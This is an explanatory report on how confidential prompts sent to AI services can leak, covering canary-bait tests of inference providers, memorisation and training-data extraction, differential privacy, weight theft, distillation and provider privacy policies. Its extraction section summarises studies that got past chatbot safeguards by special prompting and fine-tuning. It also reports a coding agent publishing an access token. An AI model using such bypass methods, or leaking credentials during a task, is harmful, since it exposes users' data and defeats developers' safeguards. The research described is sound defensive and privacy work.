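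*ChatGPT leaked private chats into Google Search (again)*, from Tom's Guide, describes a separate case caused by a software fault. When ChatGPT searched the web, it sometimes put parts of the user's prompt into the search address, and the text appeared in the analytics pages of unrelated website owners. OpenAI said the fault affected a small set of searches.

### What the missing breaches do to the estimate

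None of these incidents is a proven bulk theft of stored conversations from OpenAI's or Anthropic's own systems. This offers limited reassurance, because the two companies have run chatbots for a combined total of only about eight years. If each had a 1% chance of such a theft every year, the chance of seeing none in that time would be 92%. At 10% a year it would still be 43%, and at 30% about 6%. A very high annual chance is therefore implausible, but the record is too short to show whether it is closer to 1% or 10%.

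Undetected and unreported breaches weaken this evidence further. OpenAI told its employees in April 2023 about the break-in to its internal messaging, but the public learned of it only in July 2024, from a New York Times report that Fortune (2024) summarises. If only half of all thefts become public, a true chance of 10% would produce a public record with no thefts 66% of the time.

Some kinds of breach are probably missing more often than others. People notice an outage because it stops their work, but a thief who copies a log leaves the original in place, so the theft is easier to miss. Researchers publish what they find because they want credit, and criminals often reveal themselves when they demand money. A spy who wanted to read one company's takeover plans would neither publish them nor demand money. Researchers also spend more time on famous products, so ChatGPT may look worse than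 a small rival that nobody has examined.

EU law already requires companies to report most breaches of personal data to a supervisory authority within 72 hours of discovering them. Regulators could improve the record with a confidential register of all intrusions detected at large AI providers, including those that reached no personal data. The register would show how often attackers get in and how far they get, though it would miss intrusions that nobody notices.

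Until such data exists, the law firm should test its decision against several breach rates. Suppose a leak of its clients' documents would cost it $5 million, and running its own server would cost $60,000 a year more than using a hosted assistant. The server pays for itself only if it cuts the yearly chance of a leak by at least 1.2 percentage points. If the provider's chance is 1%, even a perfectly secure server would not be worth the money. If the provider's chance is 10%, the server would be worth the money as long as the firm's small IT team could keep its own risk below 8.8%. Deleting old conversations every month costs almost nothing and reduces the possible loss in either case.

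## Testing whether intermediaries keep prompts private

When the law firm deletes old conversations, it removes only the copies it knows about. A model router, a reseller or an inference provider may have kept others, and the firm has no right to search those companies' machines. But it can put a secret in one prompt, send that prompt to one service, and watch whether anyone uses the secret.

Security researchers call such a secret a canary. The firm might write a fictional contract containing a long, random web address on a site it owns. The address appears nowhere else, so nobody can find it by searching or guessing. If a person or program opens the address after the firm pastes the contract into an assistant, the site's log records the time and the visitor's network address, and the firm knows that the visitor got the address from that prompt. A fake password or account key works the same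 way, as long as the firm controls whatever it opens.

The test needs no help from the companies, and it covers suppliers the firm has never heard of. However, it cannot detect someone who reads the contract but ignores the bait, so a lack of detections does not prove that a provider keeps prompts private.

### Two million baited prompts

*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes a very large version of this test. HD Moore created the hacking toolkit Metasploit and is now chief research officer at Dragos, an industrial security company. Between July and November 2026, Moore's team sent about two million prompts, each with its own bait, to widely used AI services.

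The bait included links, passwords and keys to Amazon Web Services accounts. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* explains that the keys were real, but the accounts were empty and logged every action. Each secret went out in only one request, so Dragos could match any use of it to the prompt, model, router and privacy setting.

The team also traced which companies a prompt passed through. It added an image link to each request, and any system that fetched the image revealed its network address and the time of the fetch. The team then sent slightly faulty requests. Each router wrapped the next company's error message in one of its own, so the final message showed the chain of companies. Of about 2,000 routes, several hundred included a system that Dragos could not identify.

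Dragos found that intruders were stealing data from three inference providers. The earliest theft began in mid-July, and none of the providers knew until Dragos told them. In the largest case, an intruder copied every request that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October, including about 200 that contained Amazon keys. Some of those keys were in requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran, which Dragos takes to mean that the intruder was copying traffic as it arrived.

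Zero data retention could not have prevented that, because it only limits what a provider stores after serving a request. In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests had the zero-retention setting turned on. "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside," Moore wrote. The providers were handling ordinary customers' requests alongside the bait, and Dragos thinks the intruders almost certainly copied those too.

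The thieves tried some keys within hours. They listed the storage in the empty accounts, searched for more passwords and tried to add users of their own so that they could return. They also tried to switch on Amazon's hosted AI models. These attempts produced tens of thousands of calls to Amazon's systems. One attacker seems to have had access to two of the providers at once, since a single rented server used secrets from both. From 1 November the same attacker used ARTEX, an AI-driven penetration-testing tool, to check which stolen keys still worked.

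Resale might explain the interest in hosted models. Cornelißen (2026), summarising Dragos's findings in *Dragos*, reports that some of the cheap capacity on reseller marketplaces runs on stolen keys.

### Readers who did not have to break in

On one such marketplace, each request goes to the seller with the lowest price. Some sellers offered models at low prices, turned on request logging and read the requests. They appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. The Hacker News describes one in France who took passwords from two prompts and tried them by hand, then tried several of the Amazon keys from the same Mac.

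Customers could end up on this marketplace without choosing it, because another router was quietly forwarding some of its traffic there. That router's operator has since told Dragos that the forwarding has stopped. One seller on the marketplace added about 1,000 hidden tokens (fragments of text) to every prompt, so customers could not be sure what the model had received.

Dragos also found that systems belonging to a Chinese AI lab opened the links in more than half of the baited prompts sent to its models. The share was about two-thirds among requests marked for no data collection or zero data retention, so the setting offered no visible protection. The lab's systems also opened links in prompts that Dragos sent to American companies that resell its models. *Dragos Canary Study* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that the systems returned on a schedule, two or three days after a request.

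Dragos did not name the lab at first. It has since identified the lab as MiniMax, according to The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), which cites Reuters.

Large American companies also behaved somewhat unexpectedly. One was still visiting a secret link more than two months after Dragos included it in a single request to its search service. A search service has a reason to open links, but customers are unlikely to expect it to keep a private one for that long.

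### What the companies said

OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced on 22 November that the router had removed three providers and withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, each an address where a provider offers one model. OpenRouter withdrew the status from some endpoints as a precaution, so the total doesn't show how many leaked. It notified customers who might have been affected and said that the tests had not revealed any breach of its own systems.

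OpenRouter did not name the three providers. Based on a post on X, Miller (2026) writes in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that they were "apparently" Atlas Cloud, GMI Cloud and Phala. They may not be the same three providers where Dragos found intruders.

Four companies have given their own accounts. The first three in this table come from Cornelißen, and *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) describes MiniMax's.

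| Company | Its explanation | Requests affected |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An AI coding agent published an access token, and an outsider used it to download stored samples of prompts | Requests to three models, mainly on four days in June and July |
| Phala | An intruder took over a server that lacked the company's full protections, and could read requests while the model processed them | Requests to one DeepSeek model through OpenRouter, 21 October to 8 November |
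| Novita | A routing fault sent more requests to MiniMax's own service than customers had been told to expect | Some requests for MiniMax models, no dates given |
| MiniMax | A security system extracted links from requests, logged them and opened some | Some forwarded requests, including ones marked for zero retention |

Together AI's account is the best confirmation that the Dragos test worked. Together had collected the samples while testing software and kept them in a private repository. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the stolen material included five decoy credentials planted by security researchers. Together has since made zero data retention the default for new accounts. That should reduce how many stored prompts a thief could take, but it would not have helped Phala's customers, because the intruder there could read requests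 as they ran.

Novita's fault shows that a buyer can't tell from the host's name where prompts will go. A customer who chose Novita to avoid sending prompts to a Chinese developer could have had them sent there anyway. Novita said third parties might have read or stored prompts.

MiniMax says its system recorded only links and network addresses, and that it found no sign of prompts or answers reaching third parties. It has turned the system off on the routes it has confirmed and deleted the logged links. MiniMax's explanation fits much of what Dragos saw, since a scanner that opens every link would open the bait links too.

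It fits one incident less well. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent a prompt, someone posted the link it contained in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, and concluded that the person who posted it had a stored copy of the full prompt. But an employee looking into Dragos's complaint could have found the link by searching a log of links for those eight characters, then shared it with colleagues. The Feishu message shows that someone could still retrieve a customer's link after 24 days, but not that they could read the rest of the prompt.

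Many file-sharing links work for anyone who has them, so if the law firm's prompt had included a link to the takeover contract, a scanner like MiniMax's could have opened the contract. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax models, told customers who used three of those models to treat every secret they had sent as exposed, and to look for private links as well as keys and passwords.

### Databases and servers left open

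Fadilpašić (2026), in *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files*, reports that the reseller 302.ai left a database unprotected on the internet in October. More than 144,000 chat logs were open to outsiders. Nobody has confirmed malicious access, so this was an exposure and not a proven breach. A canary, meaning a secret planted in one of the logs, would probably have failed to reveal the exposure, because nothing would have triggered it if nobody took the logs.

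Researchers find this kind of fault by scanning the internet for systems that accept requests from anyone. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that a September 2026 survey by Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, only 2% of which had a login check at the web address. Some of the rest may have been test machines with nothing private on them, or may have had another form of protection, so we can't tell from the survey how many prompts were at risk.

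It does show how easily a company that leaves the large providers could make a basic mistake. If the law firm runs a model in its office, a lawyer can check for this mistake in a minute by turning off Wi-Fi on a phone and trying to reach the model over the mobile network. If the model responds without a password, anyone can use it.

### Small hosts or large developers

Much of the theft that Dragos found was in a dispersed market, although critics of centralised AI argue that gathering data in one place attracts thieves. OpenRouter alone offers more than 600 models from over 80 providers, according to Rašić's *OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security* (2026). A small host in that market may have few security staff, and a customer who asks for the cheapest offer may never learn the host's name.

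Rašić says there was no security breach, only a system working as designed while some suppliers broke their promises. That is a fair account of the resellers, but Together and Phala both describe intruders. Rašić advises customers to decide which providers they trust and tell the router to use only those, which makes sense in either case.

Each extra company that handles a prompt adds to the risk of a leak. If a prompt passes through four companies that can each read all of it, and each has a 1% yearly chance of a leak, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 3.9%. If a router instead spreads a firm's prompts over many hosts, leaks become more frequent but each exposes fewer prompts. These claims assume that the companies fail independently.

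Intermediaries may not keep prompts private, because small hosts often share software. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes an intruder who got in through a flaw in SGLang, an open-source program for running models, and could have watched requests on one server, including some in NEAR AI's confidential mode. Companies that look separate to users may also share a host. Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Monday*, list Cursor, Uber and Notion among the customers affected by the breach at Fireworks AI. It was the second incident Fireworks had disclosed, according to Ofonagoro (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts*.

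Dragos thinks customers expose their prompts least by going directly to the company that provides the model, although that company can still suffer a breach or share data with others. Whether this is good advice depends on the developer, because a customer who went directly to MiniMax would have sent every prompt to the company whose scanner opened the links.

The experiment also doesn't show how much safer the large developers are. Dragos has not published a leak rate by size of provider, and the number of leaks can't be turned into a rate without the number of prompts sent to each group. Suppose, for illustration, that it sent 1.9 million prompts through routers and small hosts and 100,000 to large developers, and that one in 50,000 leaked from each group. It would have found 38 leaks from the routers and small hosts and two from the large developers, so the first group would have looked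 19 times worse even though the risk per prompt was the same. The bait may also have attracted some thieves more than others, since a spy who had broken into a large developer to read corporate secrets might not bother to try an Amazon key.

Dragos sells security products, and GitGuardian, McDaniel's employer, recommends its own tool for keeping secrets out of prompts, so both benefit when people worry about leaks. That is a reason to be careful with their general conclusions, but there is little reason to doubt the thefts, since Together found planted credentials in its stolen data and Phala confirmed an intruder.

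A regulator could fill the main gap quite cheaply by sending 1,000 baited prompts to each of 80 providers and each of the large developers, over the same months and with the same kinds of bait. Testing the 80 providers would take only 4% as many prompts as Dragos sent. The regulator should publish how many prompts it sent to each company and how many led to any use of the bait. OpenRouter is adapting Dragos's method to test its providers continually, but it has not promised to publish such figures.

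### A test the law firm could run

The law firm could start with 300 fictional contracts, each with its own bait. The bait might include a link labelled as the document store for an invented takeover and a key to an empty cloud account. The label matters because the firm is more worried about someone who would trade on a takeover than about thieves looking for cloud accounts, like those who used Dragos's keys. The test should not include any real client's name or documents.

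The firm should spread the prompts over a month. Suppose an intruder copies all of a provider's traffic for seven hours during that month. If the firm sends all 300 prompts in a single hour, there is only about a 1% chance that the intruder will copy any of them. If a program sends one prompt every 2.4 hours, day and night, the intruder will copy about three. The firm will detect the theft only if the intruder then tries the bait.

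The firm also has to avoid triggering the bait itself. Email and chat programs often open links to check for malware or show a preview, so staff should keep the bait out of both. They should also switch off the assistant's web browsing, because the assistant may otherwise open the link to answer the question. As a control, the firm could make another 50 baited contracts, store them with the rest and never send them. If someone uses the bait in one of those, the leak is probably in the firm's own systems.

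Anyone who tries a key is almost certainly malicious. A visit to a link is harder to interpret because it might come from a scanner like MiniMax's, so the firm should ask its vendor for an explanation before cancelling the contract. The firm should keep monitoring for at least three months, because one of Dragos's links was still getting visits after two.

If nobody uses any of the 300 baits, the firm can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such prompts lead to someone trying the bait, provided the outcomes are independent. It could then follow Dragos's advice to developers and keep bait in its everyday traffic. The assistant's standing instructions are a convenient place for it because they go out with every prompt. The firm would need to change the bait about once a month so that any later use shows roughly when the prompt leaked.

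## Checking what a trained model can reveal and whether it can be stolen

Even after a provider deletes the law firm's prompts from its logs, a model already trained on them may still hold parts of the text in its weights. Anyone with an account might then extract those parts with the right prompts, without breaking into a server. To judge this risk, the firm needs to know how often models repeat their training data and how much of the evidence applies to private conversations.

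### How a model memorises text

During training, a model repeatedly predicts the next token of a text, and the training software adjusts the weights to make the right token more likely. After enough adjustments on the same passage, the model may be able to reproduce it word for word. Researchers call this memorisation, and they use the term extraction for recovering the passage from the model.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) showed in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* that GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on public web pages, could reproduce text from its training data. They generated a large amount of text with the model and picked out 1,800 samples to which GPT-2 assigned unusually high probability. More than 600 were word-for-word copies of training text, and one gave a person's name, address, email, and phone and fax numbers. Some of the copied text appeared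 in only one training document. Many researchers had expected large models to memorise very little, because developers trained them on huge collections and went through each document only a few times.

The usual test for memorisation today is to give a model the beginning of a training passage and check whether its next 50 tokens match the original exactly. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) applied this test to a family of models with public training data. A model ten times larger reproduced 19 percentage points more of the passages, and models were much more likely to reproduce passages that appeared more often in the data. The largest model completed 33% of passages after a 50-token prompt and 65% after a 450-token prompt. These rates are high because the sample deliberately included many heavily repeated passages. For training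 data as a whole, *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates between 0.1% and 10%.

A model is more likely to memorise a standard indemnity clause that thousands of firms use than the price in one takeover contract, because the clause is repeated more often. This is somewhat reassuring for the law firm, but the GPT-2 result means the firm can't rely on it.

Researchers can also measure how much of a model's output is copied from its training data. For *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues generated a billion tokens from each of nine open models and found that roughly 0.2% to 1.4% of the output matched training data. ChatGPT seemed to copy almost nothing until the team found a kind of prompt that made it drop its chat style. It then emitted training data 150 times as often, and the team recovered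 more than 10,000 passages for $200. An auditor who had asked only ordinary questions would have wrongly concluded that ChatGPT copied almost nothing.

### Telling memory from a good guess

A capable model can also produce a training passage by guessing it, especially if the passage is short, so producing the passage doesn't prove that the model memorised it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a published technique that gets a model to produce a famous quotation by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. The same technique also got the model to produce a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, long after the model's training had ended.

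Their solution is to run every test on similar text that the model cannot have seen. The researcher scores the suspect passage by how likely the model is to produce it, does the same for N unseen passages, and calculates

p = (1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high) / (N + 1).

If four out of 999 unseen passages score at least as high as the suspect passage, p is 0.5%, and guessing is an unlikely explanation. The comparison with unseen passages matters in practice. When OLMo 2, an open model, had to supply only ten tokens, it correctly completed about 7.5% of Wikipedia passages from its training data and about 1.8% of unseen ones, so about a quarter of the apparent extractions were good guesses.

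Text may be in a model's weights even if attempts to extract it fail. Cooper and colleagues found evidence that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised some book passages, even though its chance of outputting them was too small for anyone to ever obtain them by repeated prompting.

### Whole books from commercial models

Commercial chatbots have filters and training meant to stop them from reciting copyrighted text. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of these chatbots in August and September 2025. They gave the model the opening words of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly.

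The researchers recovered 95.8% of the first *Harry Potter* novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. The Claude run cost about $120 and the Gemini run $2.44. They had to get around safeguards on Claude and GPT-4.1, but not on Gemini or Grok. As a control, they tried the procedure on a novel published after all four models had finished training, and it failed at the first step.

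These are close to worst cases. The team mostly chose books that another model was known to have memorised, and most of their runs recovered no more than 10% of a book. The settings also differed between models, so the four percentages can't be used to rank them.

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) removed the safeguards in a different way, by fine-tuning. Developers let customers fine-tune some models, which means training them a little further on the customer's own examples. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full text, then gave them summaries of books that were not among the examples. The models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books. Fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels was enough to make them reproduce text by more than 30 other authors, while fine-tuning on machine-written stories made them reproduce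 very little. The safeguards had therefore only hidden the books, which must already have been in the weights.

The 85–90% figure counts any match of five words or more. By this measure, models trained on Murakami reproduced an average of 49% of another author's book, but only about 6% of the matched words, or roughly 3% of the book, were in stretches longer than 50 words. Some books were far above this average. GPT-4o, for example, reproduced 69% of *Coraline* in stretches that long.

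Developers have since replaced most of these models, and the rates for current ones could be higher or lower.

### What is known about users' conversations

Books and web pages are easier to study because researchers have the originals. Nasr and colleagues identified ChatGPT's training text by matching its output against nine terabytes of public web data. If ChatGPT had reproduced a private chat, they would not have counted it because they had no original to match it with. None of the studies described here recovered a real user's conversation from a commercial chatbot, but most used methods that could not have identified one.

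The closest evidence comes from smaller systems. In *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) attacked booking assistants. These assistants turn a customer's request into a short record, such as a restaurant, time and phone number, and developers train them on past records. In the best case, 67% of the individual details and 26% of the complete records that the attack produced were genuine. When the attacker already knew part of a record, these figures rose to 100% and more than 70%.

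The attack could not recover customers' own messages because the developers had trained the assistants to produce records, not to imitate customers. Training a chatbot only on its own side of a conversation might offer similar protection, but its answers often repeat what the user wrote. The attack also needed the probabilities that the model assigned to each word, and some services hide these probabilities.

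*Hubble* (2025) planted chats in models' training data. The models memorised the chats but could not reliably link them to the speaker's personal profile. This is somewhat reassuring for a user whose conversation never names them, but not for a law firm whose contract names the client.

Averages can also hide serious risks to a few people. *TRAP* (2026) cites an audit of medical imaging models in which an attacker trying to tell whose records were in the training data did barely better than chance overall, but was almost always right about some patients. *TRAP* also cites findings that models leak personal information at higher rates after fine-tuning, the step in which many organisations use their private records.

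A developer that trains on users' chats, where its terms allow that, could measure the risk directly. It could write 2,000 fictional contracts, add half to the training data, some once and some 100 times, and hold back the rest. It could then use the test by Cooper and colleagues to find how many the model had memorised. Outsiders can't do this without access to the training data, but a regulator could ask for the results.

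### A mathematical limit on what training reveals

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about a single record from a trained model. Suppose a developer trains a model twice, once with the record and once without it. Training is partly random, so each attempt could produce many different models. Differential privacy requires the chance of any particular result to be nearly the same with or without the record. For a training procedure M, any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible results,

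Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S] + δ.

Epsilon (ε) limits how much one record can affect the result, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. If both are zero, the record has no effect. If ε is 2, the record can make a result at most e², or about 7.4, times as likely, apart from δ. A rival who thought there was a 1% chance that a certain page was in the training data could become at most about 7% sure by studying the model. Developers usually enforce this limit by capping how much each example can change the weights and adding random noise.

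Google trained a model with a billion weights this way and described it in *VaultGemma* (2025). Its ε is at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, or about 780 words. Google tested about a million training samples and detected no memorisation, although it detected some in every earlier and later Gemma model trained without differential privacy.

That guarantee is weaker for long documents. A contract of 7,800 words would fill ten sequences, so the worst-case ε for the whole contract would be 20. Since e²⁰ is about 485 million, the guarantee would be almost meaningless. A guarantee for people who chat every day would have to cover everything each person wrote.

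The cost in accuracy is large:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B, no differential privacy | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 11% | 40% | 6% |
| HellaSwag, choosing a sensible continuation | 39% | 61% | 48% |
| ARC-Easy, school science | 52% | 71% | 51% |

Google compares VaultGemma's performance to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. Part of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 comes from Gemma 3's newer training methods. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) found that VaultGemma was also less factual, with an average factual score of 39.5% when writing about science, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3. Nobody can tell from a model this small how much performance a leading chatbot would lose if it were trained the same way.

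A developer could limit the drawbacks of differential privacy by using it only when fine-tuning on users' chats. Google warns that this gives a false sense of security, because the model may already have memorised sensitive web pages. The warning is fair, but the law firm's contract was never on the web, so protecting fine-tuning would cover what the firm cares about most, provided the developer uses chats only at that stage.

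### Stealing the weights

Weights are a valuable target because a thief who copies the file gets the result of all the developer's training and failed experiments. The thief can also remove the safeguards by fine-tuning and search for memorised text without filters or usage limits, and the developer cannot recall the copy. But the file does not contain users' stored conversations, so the theft would expose the law firm only to the extent that the model had memorised its prompts.

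A large model file helps defenders because it takes longer to copy. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Copying it takes a little over two hours at a gigabit per second, but more than nine days if the developer limits outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that speed.

In 2024, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, defined five security levels for model weights, based on which attackers a developer should be able to stop.

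| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state-backed hackers |
| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

Citing two people familiar with the matter, the Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 (summarised in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems.

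But Anthropic's own risk report from August supports the main finding. In it, the company treated sophisticated insiders, and states using chains of previously unknown software flaws, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and said that no frontier developer could stop them.

### Training on another model's answers

A competitor can copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers and trains its own model on them. The new model has different weights and usually lacks some of the original's abilities. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but Anthropic and OpenAI forbid competitors to use their models this way.

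In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (Anthropic, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In June it accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses (Ofonagoro, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, 2026). By September it was accusing seven Chinese laboratories, and ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) puts one Alibaba operation at 151 million exchanges. American agencies named six Chinese companies in an advisory on 8 September, and OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling models at the end of the month (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

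China's commerce ministry called the American allegations groundless. In Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026), a spokesperson described distillation as a common, neutral technique that American companies also use, and accused Washington of a double standard. Alibaba had not responded to a request for comment when Chen and Zhang (2026) wrote *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*.

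The ministry is right that distillation is an ordinary technique, but that doesn't answer the allegation about fraudulent accounts. Its complaint about double standards is stronger when applied to training data, since American developers trained on pirated books. Anthropic can count exchanges in its own logs, but outsiders can't easily check who was behind the accounts. The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much the Chinese models improved. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure distillation's role in China's AI sector.

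Distillation also affects users' privacy. According to ClawBeat, some laboratories bought transcripts of users' conversations from resellers, fed their own users' conversations into Claude, or secretly rerouted customers' requests to it. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) considers buying conversations especially hard to stop. If a reseller sold the law firm's conversation, the takeover contract in it could end up in a rival model's training data, even if the original developer never trained on it.

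### Fewer copies to guard

Spreading conversations over many separate stores makes each breach smaller, but this doesn't work for weights, because every copy is the whole model. Suppose each site holding the weights has an independent 1% chance of theft each year. The chance that the model is stolen in a given year is about 3% with three sites and 26% with 30. Keeping a closed model's weights in a few well-guarded places is therefore an advantage of centralised AI.

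The advantage is smaller if several developers have similar models, since a thief can choose the one with the weakest security. It also conflicts with protection against outages, because a developer that runs its model in several companies' clouds can keep it running if any one of them fails, but has to guard the weights in all of them.

Open-weight models limit the value of stealing a closed model. The best open-weight models trail the best released closed models by about four months, so stealing a released model would gain a thief roughly that much time. Stealing an unreleased model could be worth far more.

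## Reading what providers may do with conversations

The takeover contract can reach people outside the law firm without being stolen, because the terms users accept let providers keep conversations, train on them and sometimes transfer them to a new owner. Companies set out most of these permissions in a privacy policy, which they can usually change later. The policy describes what a company may do, which can be more than it does.

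A user or buyer comparing services can look for the answers to seven questions:

| Question | What to check |
|---|---|
| Does the company train models on conversations? | Whether this includes uploaded files, images and voice recordings |
| What happens if the user leaves the settings alone? | Whether training is on, and where to turn it off |
| How long does the company keep conversations? | A number of days, and the exceptions for flagged or reviewed chats |
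| Who can read them? | Employees or outside contractors, and whether they see names |
| Does the company use them for advertising? | Whether the user can refuse |
| When does it give them to courts or governments? | A promise to tell the customer first, where the law allows |
| What happens if the company is sold or goes bankrupt? | Whether the new owner has to keep the old promises |

The answers are rarely all in one document. OpenAI's were spread over at least six in 2025, and Amazon's only disclosure that it might train on chats was a notice inside the chatbot.

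### Six developers and 28 documents

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) exam ​ines the policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which by some estimates had nearly 90% of the American chatbot market. The Stanford team started from each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed its links. They also opened an account with each chatbot to collect the notices new users see. They labelled passages in the 28 documents by hand, using categories drawn mainly from California's privacy law, and a second team member checked each person's labels.

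They concluded that all six developers appear to train on consumers' chats unless the user objects. The table gives their findings for consumer services, with OpenAI's terms for business software in the last row for comparison. The consumer policies date from May 2025, except Anthropic's, whose entry the team updated before publication. Companies change these terms often, so a buyer should check the current versions.

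| Service | Trains on chats by default? | Can the user refuse? | How long it keeps chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nova | Yes, according to the notice in the chatbot | Not stated | No fixed limit |
| Anthropic Claude | Yes, since September 2025 | Yes | Five years, or 30 days if the user refuses training |
| Google Gemini | Yes | Unclear | 18 months by default, three years for chats that reviewers have read |
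| Meta AI | Yes | Not stated | No fixed limit |
| Microsoft Copilot | Yes | Yes | A limited period |
| OpenAI ChatGPT | Yes | Yes | No fixed limit |
| OpenAI API for businesses | No | The customer would have to opt in | Abuse logs for up to 30 days by default |

Google's entry is unclear because the study's text and summary table conflict. The text groups Google with Meta as offering no clear way to refuse, while the table lists one for Google. The text and table also conflict on whether OpenAI trains on uploaded documents. An ordinary user is unlikely to settle these points if five researchers working from a coding scheme can't.

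Despite the fixed periods, every developer appeared to keep some chats indefinitely, mostly for safety investigations or quality checks. Google and OpenAI disclosed that people may read chats to improve the models, and Google asked users not to enter anything confidential. That request alone is reason enough for the law firm not to put a client's contract into a consumer Gemini account. Reviewers may also learn whose chat they are reading. Contract workers for Meta told reporters that they routinely saw identifying details, and the reporters identified at least one person from the chats.

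Only Microsoft described removing names, phone numbers and similar details from chats before training on them. Even without those details, a description of an unannounced takeover can identify the client.

The developers' policies on children also differed. Anthropic did not accept users under 18, though it did not check ages. Microsoft did not train Copilot on data from signed-in users under 18, and Google trained on teenagers' chats only if they opted in. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI accepted users from the age of 13 and disclosed no separate rule for minors, so King and colleagues infer that all three probably trained on minors' chats.

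The study covers what companies wrote, so it can't show what data went into any model. A company that says it "may" train on chats might use only a small sample of them, or none. A regulator could find out by asking the company for a list of the data used in a particular training run.

### Promises that changed

Until September 2025, Anthropic, unlike the other five, trained on consumers' chats only if users had opted in. That August it announced that it would train on these chats unless users objected, and existing users saw a pop-up with the training switch already on.

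Default settings matter because most people don't change them. Suppose a service has ten million users and only 5% change the training setting. The developer can train on the chats of 500,000 people if users have to opt in, and 9.5 million if they have to opt out, even if users' views about privacy are the same in both cases.

Users who accepted Anthropic's new default also had more to lose in a breach, because the company could keep their chats for five years instead of 30 days.

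In October 2025 Meta announced that it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose the posts and advertisements they see on Facebook and Instagram. Someone who asks Meta AI about hiking may then see advertisements for boots. The change took effect on 16 December, though not at first in the EU, Britain or South Korea. Meta promised not to use conversations about subjects such as health, religion or politics for advertising, but users could opt out altogether only by no longer talking to the AI.

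Companies can also train AI on data from their other products. Microsoft's policy allowed it to do this with people's use of its search engine and their interactions with its advertisements. A company with many products has more ways to use a conversation than one that sells only a chatbot.

The law firm can protect itself a little by saving a dated copy of the terms on the day it signs up. It can then show what the provider had promised when a lawyer uploaded a document.

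### When a court wants the chats

ChatGPT users normally expect a deleted conversation to be gone within 30 days. In May 2025 a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep, for most ChatGPT users, all the output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had chosen to delete. The New York Times had sued OpenAI for training on its articles without permission and wanted to look for evidence that ChatGPT reproduced them.

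OpenAI objected that the order broke its promises to people outside the lawsuit, but a second judge upheld it. OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025, though the chats it had already saved remained available for the case. The order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or API customers with zero data retention. Zero retention protects customers by leaving nothing to preserve, but only if the provider keeps its promise not to store their data.

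The newspaper then asked for the chats themselves. In November 2025 the judge ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations after removing identifying details, and a second judge upheld that decision in January 2026. OpenAI argued that nearly all of them were irrelevant to the case. The newspaper's side reasonably replied that nobody can measure how often ChatGPT copies articles using only chats that OpenAI selects. The court restricted who could see the sample, but lawyers and experts could still read conversations from users who had never expected anyone to see what they wrote and had no practical chance to object.

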